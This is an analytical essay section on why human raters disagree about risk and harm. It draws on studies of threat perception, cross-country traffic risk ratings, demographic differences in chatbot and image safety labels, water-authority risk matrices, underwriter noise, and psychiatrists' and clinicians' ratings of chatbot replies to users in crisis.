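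### Disagreement that remains after removing level

The simplest way to test whether raters differ only in how they use the scale is to put everyone's ratings on the same scale and see whether the raters still disagree. Tompkinson, Mileva and colleagues (2023) did this with simulated bomb calls in *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues*. Twelve speakers recorded two sentences about a bomb at York Station, and 85 listeners rated from 0 to 100 how threatening the recordings sounded. About 20 listeners heard each recording.

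The ratings varied more within recordings than between them. The researchers drew random groups of 12 listeners, the size of a jury. The gap between the highest and lowest rating in a group averaged between 58 and 77 points, depending on the recording. If the listeners had chosen numbers at random, the average gap would have been 85.

Next, the researchers subtracted each listener's mean from that listener's ratings and divided by the listener's standard deviation. This removes level differences and differences in how much of the scale listeners used, like the one between A and D. The ratings still showed the same pattern, and Tompkinson and colleagues concluded that the listeners truly disagreed about the threat.

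Level differences can't explain the result, but the listeners didn't rate the recordings again later, so some of the disagreement may have been momentary. Dividing each listener's ratings by their standard deviation can also exaggerate the disagreement. Someone who heard no difference between the recordings and moved the slider by a few points at random would end up with ratings as spread out as everyone else's.

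The recordings also differed little from one another. All the callers mentioned the same bomb in nearly the same words, so only their voices could make one call more threatening than another. If half the calls had been about a lost umbrella, the same listeners might have agreed well overall. They would still have disagreed about each bomb call, so it is reasonable to say that those calls divided listeners, but the comparison of spread within and between recordings depends heavily on which calls the researchers chose.

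### Agreement about categories, disagreement about cases

By contrast, the four raters in *DisaBench* seem to have differed only in how high their ratings were overall. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, although their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

But the rankings cover twelve categories, each containing 10 to 32 of the 175 prompts. Averaging over a category smooths out disagreements about individual prompts, just as averaging over people smoothed out disagreements about photographs. Two raters can agree that stereotyping is worse than poor service while disagreeing about which prompts involve the worst stereotyping. The raters could therefore have pattern differences even with a rank correlation of 0.99 between their category rankings.

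The raters may have had many disagreements, judging by their labels for individual AI responses. Two of the four raters labelled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, and they disagreed about 143. Based on the published percentages, both raters called 67 responses harmful, which is only about a third of the 210 that at least one rater called harmful. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31.

Some of these disputes could have arisen because strict raters call more responses harmful than lenient ones do. But differences in strictness don't easily explain why agreement varied so much by topic. Kappa was only 0.09 for responses that might express pity and 0.18 for those that might ignore a person's disability, while raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. *DisaBench* attributes this variation to real disagreement within the disability community about what counts as harm. That seems plausible,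 although kappa also depends on how common each answer is, and some categories contained only about 30 responses.

The paper also reports that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that person's own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings, which would give everyone nearly the same top categories. The raters may have differed slightly near the top of the list, but with four raters, such differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

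If raters differ only in how high they rate overall, they agree on the order of the prompts even when one rates a prompt 2 and another rates it 4. Subtracting each rater's average would bring their ratings together. This adjustment is right for finding the worst prompts but wrong for deciding which responses to block, because it would hide the fact that a strict rater would block more responses than a lenient one.

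### Stable raters or difficult items?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a similar way of splitting up the labels people give to text. Their model includes the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies, passing circumstances such as tiredness, and the annotator's interpretation of the item. The last three correspond roughly to level, occasion and pattern differences. Item difficulty, however, reflects how often people get an item wrong, whereas the scenario effect raises or lowers everyone's rating.

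They tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four annotators reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. This second review is close to the repeated ratings that the other studies lack.

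Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators explained the disagreement better than the difficulty of the sentences did. But their results depend on what counts as an error. The variances in this table are on the log-odds scale, so only their relative sizes matter:

| What the model predicts | Variance between items | Variance between people |
|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 |
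| An annotator later rejects their own label | About 0 | 1.41 |
| A reviewer accepts a label | 0.94 | 1.16 between reviewers, 0.02 between the original annotators |

The items matter about six times as much as the people when the consensus is the standard, but they don't matter at all when the standard is each person's own later judgement. The 1.41 describes how often people changed their minds or found fault with their own earlier work. It doesn't directly measure disagreement between people, because someone could do either of those things often and still have the same views as everyone else.

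The reviews are the best evidence for the conclusion. Some reviewers were consistently harder to satisfy than others, and some pairs of people accepted each other's labels more often than we would expect from their general habits (the variance for this pair effect was 0.23). The pair effect looks like a pattern difference, but 4 of the 16 pairs were people reviewing their own labels, and people may find their own reasoning convincing. The researchers also point out that two people may agree because they share a bad habit, such as judging by how many words the sentences have in common.

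Ambiguous items also had about nine times the odds of getting a label that differed from the consensus. This seems to suggest that the items contribute more to the spread than the raters do, but a strong link was almost guaranteed because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly by how people had labelled them.

With only four annotators, any estimate of how much people vary is very rough, and one unusually strict person could account for much of the variation. The annotators also judged logic rather than danger, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to risk ratings.

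The distinction still matters for risk ratings. A scenario that is difficult in itself should divide the next panel too, but a division caused by two raters with unusual standards may disappear when other people replace them. This is another reason to have new raters judge a scenario before calling it divided.

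## Do countries, social groups and professions see different dangers?

Groups can differ in the same two ways as individuals. Drivers in one country may rate every road as riskier than drivers in another do (a level difference), or they may worry about speed while the others worry about sudden manoeuvres (a pattern difference). On a numerical scale, only a pattern difference changes which scenarios people disagree about most.

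Suppose a share w of the panel belongs to one group and the rest belong to another. If the two groups' average ratings of a scenario are d points apart, the gap adds this much to the scenario's variance:

w(1 − w)d²

Suppose two groups are the same size and the ratings within each have a standard deviation of 2. If one group rates every scenario a point higher than the other, the variance of every scenario rises from 4 to 4.25, and the order of scenarios from most to least disagreement doesn't change. If the groups' average ratings match on every scenario except one, where they differ by four points, that scenario's variance doubles to 8 and the others stay at 4.

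This stops being true near the ends of the scale, or when people can answer only "safe" or "dangerous". A stricter group then disagrees with the others about borderline scenarios but agrees about clear ones. Researchers often convert ratings of AI output into yes-or-no labels, which can make a difference in strictness look like a disagreement about particular items.

### Traffic slides in four countries

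Sivak and Soler (1986) compared Spanish and US drivers in *Driver risk-perception in Spain and the U.S.A* and found that the Spanish drivers rated the same traffic slides as riskier. Country, driver group and sex accounted for 34.4% of the variance in the ratings, features of the scenes for another 15.2%, and interactions between these two sets of factors for 4.1%.

In these figures, who rates a scene accounts for more than twice as much of the variance as what is in it. The study's abstract doesn't specify whether this is the variance of individual ratings or of group averages, and the shares could be very different for each. Suppose each data point was the average of ten people's ratings, and the unexplained 46.3% came entirely from differences between individuals. Averaging would have divided the variance from those differences by ten, so in single ratings it would be ten times as large.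 The total variance would be 517 instead of 100, and country, driver group and sex would account for only 34.4 / 517, or 7%. The 15.2% also covers only the features that the researchers analysed, so the scenes themselves may matter more than that figure suggests.

The ratio between the shares is more informative because averaging over people doesn't change it. Overall differences between groups accounted for about eight times as much variance as the interactions did. The groups therefore differed mostly in how high their ratings were overall, which would have added a similar amount of spread to every scene.

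In the four-country study by Sivak and colleagues, Spanish drivers gave the highest average rating of the four groups to 54.5 of the 100 slides (ties count as fractions), and US drivers gave the lowest to 45. Brazilian drivers gave the highest rating to 31.5 slides and the lowest to 27, which suggests that they found different scenes dangerous than the other drivers did.

To see what drivers were responding to, the researchers coded 23 features of the scenes and estimated how much each feature affected each driver's ratings when the others stayed the same. The average weights for ten of the features differed significantly between countries, including these four:

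| Feature of the scene | US | Spain | West Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible need for quick action | 0.126 | 0.049 | 0.080 | 0.006 |
| Speed of 90 km/h or more | 0.010 | 0.127 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Too little following distance | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.040 |
| Pedestrians or cyclists present | −0.102 | −0.065 | −0.053 | 0.002 |

US drivers hardly reacted to speed, while Spanish drivers reacted to it more than to a possible need for quick action. Sivak and Soler had reported the same contrast, although the two studies may have shared some drivers. The negative weights for pedestrians and cyclists mean that they made a scene seem safer. The researchers suggest that drivers see pedestrians and cyclists as less dangerous than cars and trucks, which makes sense if drivers were thinking mainly of their own safety.

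These pattern differences are statistically clear but small. The features were mostly unrelated to one another, so squaring a feature's weight gives roughly the share of variance in a driver's ratings that the feature explains. Even the Spanish weight for speed corresponds to less than 2%.

The differences may also have little to do with nationality. The drivers in each country came mainly from one city, and the cities had between 120,000 and 800,000 people. The US drivers were paid, while the Spanish and Brazilian drivers weren't. "High likelihood of an accident" may also not mean quite the same thing in all four languages.

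### The same hazard, a different threshold

US drivers don't always give the lowest ratings. In *Risk perception*, Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues (2020) showed 800 people one-minute dashcam videos from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe, and asked them to press a key whenever the situation became risky. US viewers pressed it more often than viewers from India, Western Europe or elsewhere. But 72% of the US viewers were women, compared with about a third of the others, and they were older on average. Which country's viewers report more risk may therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

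Viewers from different countries also reacted to different hazards in the videos. Indian viewers reacted less than most others to a car standing still on an Indian highway, and less to motorcycles and other two-wheelers. However, they reacted more than Western Europeans when the camera car overtook a vehicle in the right-hand lane. Venezuelan viewers were better at noticing inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan city. With familiarity, people may stop worrying about common hazards but also learn to spot ones that strangers miss.

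People may see a danger and still rate it low. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite experiments by Ventsislavova and colleagues in which Chinese drivers responded to 70.1% of the hazards in traffic videos, Spanish drivers to 80.3% and UK drivers to 85.4%. In a follow-up, drivers from all three countries were equally good at predicting what would happen next. The Chinese drivers apparently saw the same events coming but had a higher threshold for reporting them as hazards.

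### Early studies of chatbot safety

Research on AI output has mostly compared social groups within a country. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104.

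Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these ratings to test which groups shared a view. Their group association index is

(agreement within the group) / (agreement between the group and everyone else)

An index of 1 means that people agree with their own group about as much as with outsiders. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. Race and ethnicity did, and combinations of race and gender had larger effects. The index was 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women, which means that Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

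There were only nine White men and nine Asian women, so one or two unusual people could have changed either result considerably. Only the White men's index remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the White men's cohesion to their strong tendency to answer "safe", which they did nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Their cohesion could therefore reflect a level difference, since the index doesn't distinguish a shared threshold from a shared view of which conversations are worst.

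### Images and larger groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, dealt with the problem of small groups by recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The 637 people who passed quality checks rated 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, for harm to themselves and to others. Each image got about 32 ratings. The researchers favoured images that had already divided trained reviewers, so the resulting dataset, DIVE, isn't typical of AI output.

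The differences between broad groups were small. The table shows the chance that a random member of one group gives a higher rating than a random member of another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z (18–27) higher than Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

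If the ratings followed bell curves, 0.57 would correspond to a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether a rater was Black or White would then explain only about 1.5% of the variance in those two groups' ratings. All the gaps were narrower when people rated harm to others, so part of the difference may reflect how the images affected people personally rather than how harmful they thought the images were in general.

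Combinations of ethnicity and age had the highest association indices, at nearly 1.4 for Black Gen Z raters and about 1.3 for Black millennials. The index for all Black raters was 1.12. No combination of age and gender had a significant index. Race and gender mattered most in the chatbot results, but the two findings are compatible because Prabhakaran and colleagues had too few people in some combinations of race and age to test them. Given this difference, neither study establishes which traits matter for risk ratings in general.

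Rastogi and colleagues also looked for images that one group would flag and the other raters would pass. They repeatedly drew five ratings from the group and five from the other raters, and kept the images for which the two averages usually fell on opposite sides of a threshold. For each type of harm, women flagged between 9 and 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men did, as would be expected if women were simply stricter.

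The results for ethnicity depended more on the type of harm. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, taken as separate groups, each flagged 24 to 28 images that everyone else passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the "bias" category. A group that made up only a small part of the panel could easily be outvoted on all of these images.

### Cultural values

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings, the only ones they could find that recorded both raters' demographic traits and their country. They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which places societies on two axes, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression.

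A baseline model gave each rater and each item its own average. Adding the raters' age, gender and ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 5.25% on average, and adding their cultural zone reduced it by 5.08%. In six of the eight collections, cultural zone improved the predictions even after the model accounted for demographic traits.

Each set of traits explains only about 5% of the variance between raters. This variance is in how high or low each person rates overall, because the model gives each person a single adjustment for all items. The 5% figures therefore can't show how much groups disagree about particular items.

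To study that, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map of values into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. One was a comment attacking the Catholic Church for being slow to change. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant considered it harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. Another item praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant considered it harmful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival-oriented quadrant.

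About 10% of items in most of the collections met this definition, falling to about 3% when the researchers required more certainty. The 10% figure probably overstates real cultural disagreement, because a quadrant needed only three raters to count. If two quadrants had three raters each, and 30% of people in both would call an item unsafe, the item would still qualify about 17% of the time by chance. Most of the collections averaged at least 26 raters per item, which should reduce this problem, but the raters were unevenly spread across the quadrants.

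Some of the 10% also comes from differences in strictness. In one collection, people from two quadrants, in the United States and India, rated 990 chatbot conversations. Of the 130 conversations that only one quadrant would call unsafe, 107 were unsafe only to the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant and 23 only to the other. If the quadrants had been equally strict and had only ordered the conversations differently, these numbers should have been about equal. Instead, the traditional quadrant would call 84 more conversations unsafe overall.

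### Small on average, large on some items

The main objection to demographic explanations is that they predict individual ratings badly. In DIVE, guessing that the Black rater in each pair of Black and White raters gave the higher rating would be right only 57% of the time, counting ties as half. According to Saakyan and colleagues, earlier work by Orlikowski, Davani and others found that people's moral values or individual rating behaviour predict safety labels better than broad demographic traits do. If so, recruiting raters by age and ethnicity may produce a panel that looks diverse but has a narrow range of views.

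As expected, rating habits predict well. Someone who has rated the last fifty images as harmful will probably rate the next one as harmful too, but the habit doesn't explain why they rate images that way. Values may explain this better. They could also account for part of the difference between countries, in which case nationality would be a crude stand-in for values. Saakyan and colleagues defend using such stand-ins partly because asking every rater about their values is expensive.

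A difference between groups can be small on average but large on a few items. Suppose two equally large groups rate 100 items, and the ratings within each group have a variance of 2. The groups' average ratings are the same on 95 items and three points apart on the other five. Across all 100 items, group membership explains about 5% of the variance among ratings of the same item, but on those five items it explains 53%. A researcher who saw only the overall figure might reasonably conclude that group membership didn't matter.

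This reply works only if the large differences are real. With enough groups and items, some pairs of groups will differ widely on some items by chance, especially when each group supplies only a few ratings. The comment about the Catholic Church is a plausible example of a real difference because traditional societies tend to be more religious, but Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divides they found are not easy to explain. New raters from the same groups should judge the items with large differences before anyone treats those differences as cultural disagreements.

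Even then, the traits are more useful for choosing a panel than for interpreting one person's answer. An organisation that recruits from several countries is more likely to find the five divisive items, but it shouldn't assume that a particular Spanish driver will worry about speed.

### Reviewers, policy specialists and engineers

Training can divide people as much as nationality does. In the DICES study, Aroyo and colleagues also had safety specialists label the 350 conversations. The specialists were much stricter overall than the other raters. Their label differed from the other raters' majority view on 34% of the conversations. Only the specialists said "unsafe" on 30%, and only the majority did on 4%.

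With images, by contrast, safety specialists can be more lenient than the public. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier analysis of the ratings that became DIVE, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) compared the diverse panel with five reviewers trained in safety policy. They report that for a quarter of the images, most of the reviewers said safe but the panel said unsafe. The gap was widest for images involving bias.

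All five reviewers called 55 of the 1,000 images unsafe, and none called another 366 unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues found that even when the reviewers were unanimous, raters from different demographic groups perceived some of the images differently.

The reviewers may have agreed more than the panel because they worked from shared guidelines, which would bring their answers together even if their private opinions differed. They also chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure", while the panel rated harm on five levels, which left more room to disagree. And a group as small as five can be unanimous by chance. Whether clinicians and engineers agree among themselves more than laypeople do is a separate question from whether they agree with laypeople.

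Researchers who study AI risks also differ by profession, but in a limited way. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, mostly recruited through one conference. Respondents used five-point scales to rate the overall risk and imminence of four scenarios: programmers losing their skills, minority languages disappearing, biased automated decisions, and human extinction. Imminence meant the likelihood that a scenario had "already manifested".

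The respondents broadly agreed on how the risks ranked. They rated biased decisions and human extinction as the greater risks, and biased decisions and lost skills as the more imminent ones. Governance researchers rated the risks as more imminent overall, averaging 2.58, compared with 2.12 for sociotechnical researchers (who study AI's effects on people and society) and 2.02 for technical researchers. The fields didn't differ significantly in their ratings of overall risk.

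The gap between governance and technical researchers looks like a level difference, but the evidence is thin. The published test statistic implies that a random imminence rating from a governance researcher would exceed one from a technical researcher a little over 60% of the time. The test treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The only scenario with a significant gap was disappearing languages, which governance researchers rated at 2.48 and technical researchers at 1.60. With only four scenarios and 25 governance researchers, it is hard to tell whether governance researchers consider every risk more imminent or mainly the loss of languages.

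## Do experts agree more, and why can the gravest cases divide them most?

Professional risk assessors may not agree more than the public does, even though they share training, vocabulary and often a written procedure. The ultrasound operators described earlier were all professionals, yet two of them gave the same heart the same grade only about half the time.

### The same procedure, different scores

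Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019), in *Are We Objective?*, surveyed 77 people at four water authorities in Melbourne. All had the authority to make decisions about water projects and had assessed risks at work. Each scored seven fictional projects using their employer's procedure. The four procedures were similar because they followed the same international standard.

The procedure uses a risk matrix. The assessor rates the likelihood of harm and its consequences from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two numbers. A score of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 9 medium, 10 to 16 high and 20 to 25 extreme.

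| Fictional project | Average score | Range of about two-thirds of scores | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a pipe along a busy road | 6.7 | 3–10 | 1, 20 |
| Building a pump station | 10.0 | 5–15 | 1, 20 |
| Building a recycled water plant | 10.7 | 5–16 | 2, 25 |
| Running a water-saving campaign | 8.2 | 3–13 | 1, 20 |
| Recycling water for drinking | 13.7 | 7–20 | 2, 25 |
| Treating water with radiation | 12.6 | 7–19 | 1, 25 |
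| Removing fluoride from the supply | 10.2 | 4–16 | 1, 25 |

Every project got at least one "low" and one "extreme" score. Two unusual assessors out of 77 are enough to produce that result, so the range of the middle two-thirds of scores is more informative. That range is still wide, running from medium to extreme for recycled drinking water.

The published ranges also allow a rough estimate of single-rater reliability. Differences between projects account for only about 15% of the variance in individual scores, measured on the square-root scale that the researchers used because multiplication stretches the high scores. The similar estimate for members of the public judging dashcam photographs was 13%. Both figures depend on how much the scenarios differed, so they don't prove that professionals are no more reliable than the public.

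The matrix itself makes small differences larger. An assessor who answers 3 for both likelihood and consequences gets a 9, which is medium, while a colleague who answers 4 for both gets a 16, which is high.

Experience with a type of project made little difference to the spread. The first four projects in the table were routine for a water authority, and the other three were not. The unfamiliar projects scored higher, averaging 12.2 compared with 8.9, but their standard deviation on the square-root scale averaged only slightly more, at 0.92 compared with 0.85. Assessors disagreed most about fluoride removal, followed by the routine water-saving campaign, which divided them more than radiation treatment did. This may be because the main danger in both fluoride removal and the campaign is how the public will react, and a background in engineering may not help much in predicting that.

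Differences between employers don't explain the spread either. For three of the four routine projects, the range expected to contain 95% of scores ran from low to extreme within every authority. For the fourth, the pipe replacement, it stopped at "high" in three of the four authorities.

A better explanation is that the assessors were scoring different dangers. *Water management?* (Kosovac and Davidson, 2020) reports that assessors quickly connected each project with their own experience or something in the news, and so imagined different scenarios. Scores were higher when people imagined deaths and felt dread, or when the project was new to them. In Kosovac, Hurlimann and Davidson's *Water Experts’ Perception of Risk for New and Unfamiliar Water Projects* (2017), one person commenting on the radiation project worried about operators' exposure to radiation, while another listed a catastrophic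 failure of the plant and harm to the environment. According to the Australian Water Association's *Making decisions about water can be a risky business*, assessors named community backlash and damage to the organisation's reputation more consistently than public health, cost or safety. Two assessors can both follow the matrix correctly and still get very different scores if one is thinking about angry customers and the other about irradiated staff.

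More time to think may not resolve the disagreement. Ball and Watt, whose work Kosovac and colleagues build on, studied risk matrices for hazards in public leisure and travel. They found that ratings stayed widely scattered even after long reflection and learning, and traced the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs.

The podcast The Safety of Work discussed the water study and raised the possibility that there is no common answer. It may be too early to conclude this, because nobody told the assessors which harm to score. If they had been told to consider only public health, for instance, their scores might have been much closer together.

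### Two prices for one risk

Insurance underwriters put a price on risk, so their disagreements are easy to measure. Kahneman describes a test in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). An insurance company wrote realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 of its underwriters priced them. The measure of disagreement was the difference between two underwriters' premiums divided by the average of the two.

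The median difference between underwriters' premiums was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). If one underwriter asked for $10,000, a colleague who differed by that much would have asked for about $17,600 or $5,700. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman says that the company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%, such as premiums of $10,000 and $11,050. The median difference in what the company's claims adjusters would pay for identical claims was 43%.

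A company can easily overlook disagreement on this scale if its experts seldom judge the same case independently. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony points out that when the boss gives an opinion first, everyone else tends to move towards it. Experts who agree in a meeting might therefore have disagreed if asked separately. Sibony also describes an investment firm that gave its analysts the same accounts for one company and found that any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average.

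However, a premium reflects business decisions as well as risk. Suppose two underwriters agree that a bank has a 2% chance of losing $500,000 to fraud, for an expected loss of $10,000. One may add a small margin to win the customer, while the other adds a large one. Some of the 55% could therefore reflect different views about pricing rather than about risk.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

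In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists judged how well chatbots respond to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, varying the messages across three levels of clinical severity and three levels of directness, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. The psychiatrists each rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. They had a written description of each score and a 90-minute session to practise and discuss their differences.

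They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, here a measure of single-rater reliability, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the chatbot explained its limits) to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood, even though the likelihood scale used explicit percentages. A 4, for example, meant a 1–20% chance that the user would act on harmful content.

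The harm figures may make the disagreement look worse than it was. On both harm scales a 5 meant no harm, and one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave average ratings of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. If most of the replies were nearly harmless, the correlations may be low partly because the replies differed little. C seems to have considered the replies inadequate but safe. On the scales in the paper's appendix, C's high ratings mean that C saw the least potential harm, although the paper interprets them as a sign that C saw the most.

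Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers describe as systematic disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative because some raters give higher scores overall than others, so this result doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 2, another gave every reply a 3 and a third gave every reply a 4, alpha would be about −0.5. On boundaries, Rater C gave nearly every reply a 2, while Rater A's average was 3.8.

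The psychiatrists also disagreed somewhat more about graver cases. The researchers measured this with the mean absolute deviation, which is 0.44 for ratings of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5. These are six of the ten types of risk in the study:

| What a harmful reply might do | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
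| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Support continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Punish behaviour related to ADHD | 0.461 |

The paper reports that disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but it was slightly higher for hallucinations. The mean absolute deviation was 0.552 for cases of high clinical severity, 0.497 for moderate and 0.512 for low.

These differences are modest. The deviation was 30% larger for suicide than for ADHD, and 11% larger for high-severity cases than for moderate ones. The researchers report that the gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022). But if they chose those two types after seeing the results, the p-value overstates the evidence, because the highest and lowest of ten averages will often differ noticeably by chance.

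This can fit the usual pattern, in which raters agree at the ends of the scale and disagree in the middle. In the traffic studies, "the middle" means a middling risk rating. In the psychiatrist study, "high severity" describes the user's condition, while the ratings describe the chatbot's reply. A reply to a suicidal user can therefore get a middling rating, where the scale leaves the most room for disagreement, while a reply to someone with ADHD may get almost all 4s and 5s.

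### Agreeing about the danger, disagreeing about the response

Two doctors may both rate a patient at extreme risk of suicide but make opposite decisions about admission. One wants to admit the patient immediately, and the other fears that a forced admission would destroy the patient's trust.

Something similar may explain why the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide. They would presumably all have said that a clear statement of suicidal intent was grave, but the researchers set the severity of each case, and the psychiatrists rated only the replies.

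In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally accepted replies that avoided harm even if they did little to help. Expert B was more concerned that a cold or generic reply might make a person close the chat and never seek help again. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know, and so wanted it to state its limits.

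Safety and warmth may conflict more in a crisis. Suppose one psychiatrist gives safety a weight of 0.8 and warmth 0.2, while another does the reverse. A reply that sends a suicidal user straight to a crisis line and says little else might deserve a 5 for safety and a 2 for warmth. The first psychiatrist would rate it 4.4 and the second 2.6. A friendly reply about forgetting homework might deserve a 5 for safety and a 4 for warmth, and they would rate it 4.8 and 4.2. Their weights are the same in both cases, but they differ by 1.8 points on the crisis reply and only 0.6 on the homework reply, because the crisis reply gives up more warmth for safety.

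The study doesn't test this explanation directly. The largest gaps between the psychiatrists were on boundaries and empathy, and C was strict about boundaries in nearly every reply. A constant difference like this increases disagreement about ADHD as much as about suicide, so it can't explain why suicide divided the psychiatrists more. Their priorities must also have clashed more in some cases than in others, as in the example.

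The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had coherent reasons, but they can't show how common each approach is. Only one psychiatrist took each approach, so we can't separate the approach from that person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings afterwards, and may have made them sound more principled than they were. None of them rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could have been momentary. The researchers call their result an "existence proof", and three raters can support little more than that.

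They also argue that better instructions couldn't have resolved the disagreement, which seems too strong a claim for boundaries. The description of a 2 combined two faults, having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, and many replies presumably had only the first. C gave a high rating only if a chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. Rating the two faults separately would have removed some of the confusion, but it wouldn't have settled whether a chatbot should include a disclaimer.

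Other medical studies provide mixed support for the idea that experts agree more about danger than about what to do. In *Life-threatening danger assessments of penetrating injuries in Eastern Danish clinical forensic medicine*, two forensic specialists agreed strongly about how dangerous injuries were (weighted kappa of 0.87) but weakly about whether to make a danger assessment at all (0.43). The 0.87 covers only the cases they decided to assess, which may have been the clearer ones.

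*Accuracy of telepsychiatric assessment of new routine outpatient referrals* reports substantial agreement about patients' risk to themselves but only slight agreement about risk overall. Agreement about treatment also varied: it was substantial for drugs (0.72), moderate for community support (0.55), and not statistically significant for psychological treatment. Experts can therefore agree about a response if their profession has a settled view of it, but psychiatric emergency services may lack one. In *Dr. Way and Colleagues Reply*, Way expressed concern about confusion over what the goals of such a service should be. Psychiatrists with different goals could assess a patient identically and still disagree about whether to send the patient home.

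### Clinicians who agreed about suicide

Clinicians agreed much more in another study of chatbots and suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, evaluated VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots. AI models played users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 simulated conversations with chatbots, and three clinicians from a pool of six rated each one.

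The clinicians assessed whether the chatbot had noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, been supportive and respected the limits of AI. They could answer each question with "best practice", "suboptimal" (imperfect but unlikely to do harm) or "high potential for harm", or mark it as not applicable. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 across all five questions, compared with 0.15 across the psychiatrists' eight. All three clinicians gave the same answer 75% of the time.

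The difference probably has several causes. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, many of which anyone could check, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. They also trained together and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. And they all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so they may already have shared its approach to risk. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the agreement.

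When the clinicians disagreed, they often chose opposite ratings. In 27.5% of the disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". Only 22.3% were between "best practice" and "suboptimal". If the clinicians had differed only in their thresholds, they should mostly have chosen neighbouring categories.

The scoring rule probably explains many of these disagreements. The worst item determines each question's rating, so one serious fault is enough for "high potential for harm". Suppose two clinicians agree that a chatbot was kind, encouraged professional care and suggested calling a friend. If one thinks it should also have given a crisis number and the other thinks the user didn't need one, that single item can put their ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

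The clinicians also rated how suicidal each simulated user seemed, on four levels from "none" to "imminent". Of 208 ratings, 149 matched the level the designers intended, 55 were one level away and only 4 were further away. This is indirect evidence of agreement among the clinicians, because it compares them with the designers. But if nearly all their ratings are within one level of the same target, they can rarely be far apart. The clinicians disagreed more sharply about the chatbot's response, particularly on the question about guiding users to human care, which had 34% disagreement. This fits the idea that people agree more easily about danger than about the right response, though the scoring rule also made disagreements about the response look more extreme.

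### Judging violent extremists

Structured tools can also produce good agreement about danger itself. The VERA-2R, which is unrelated to VERA-MH, helps professionals assess whether someone is likely to commit ideologically motivated violence. Assessors rate 34 indicators, such as commitment to an ideology that justifies violence, and 11 additional ones about criminal history, upbringing and mental disorders. They then judge the overall risk as low, moderate or high, without using a formula.

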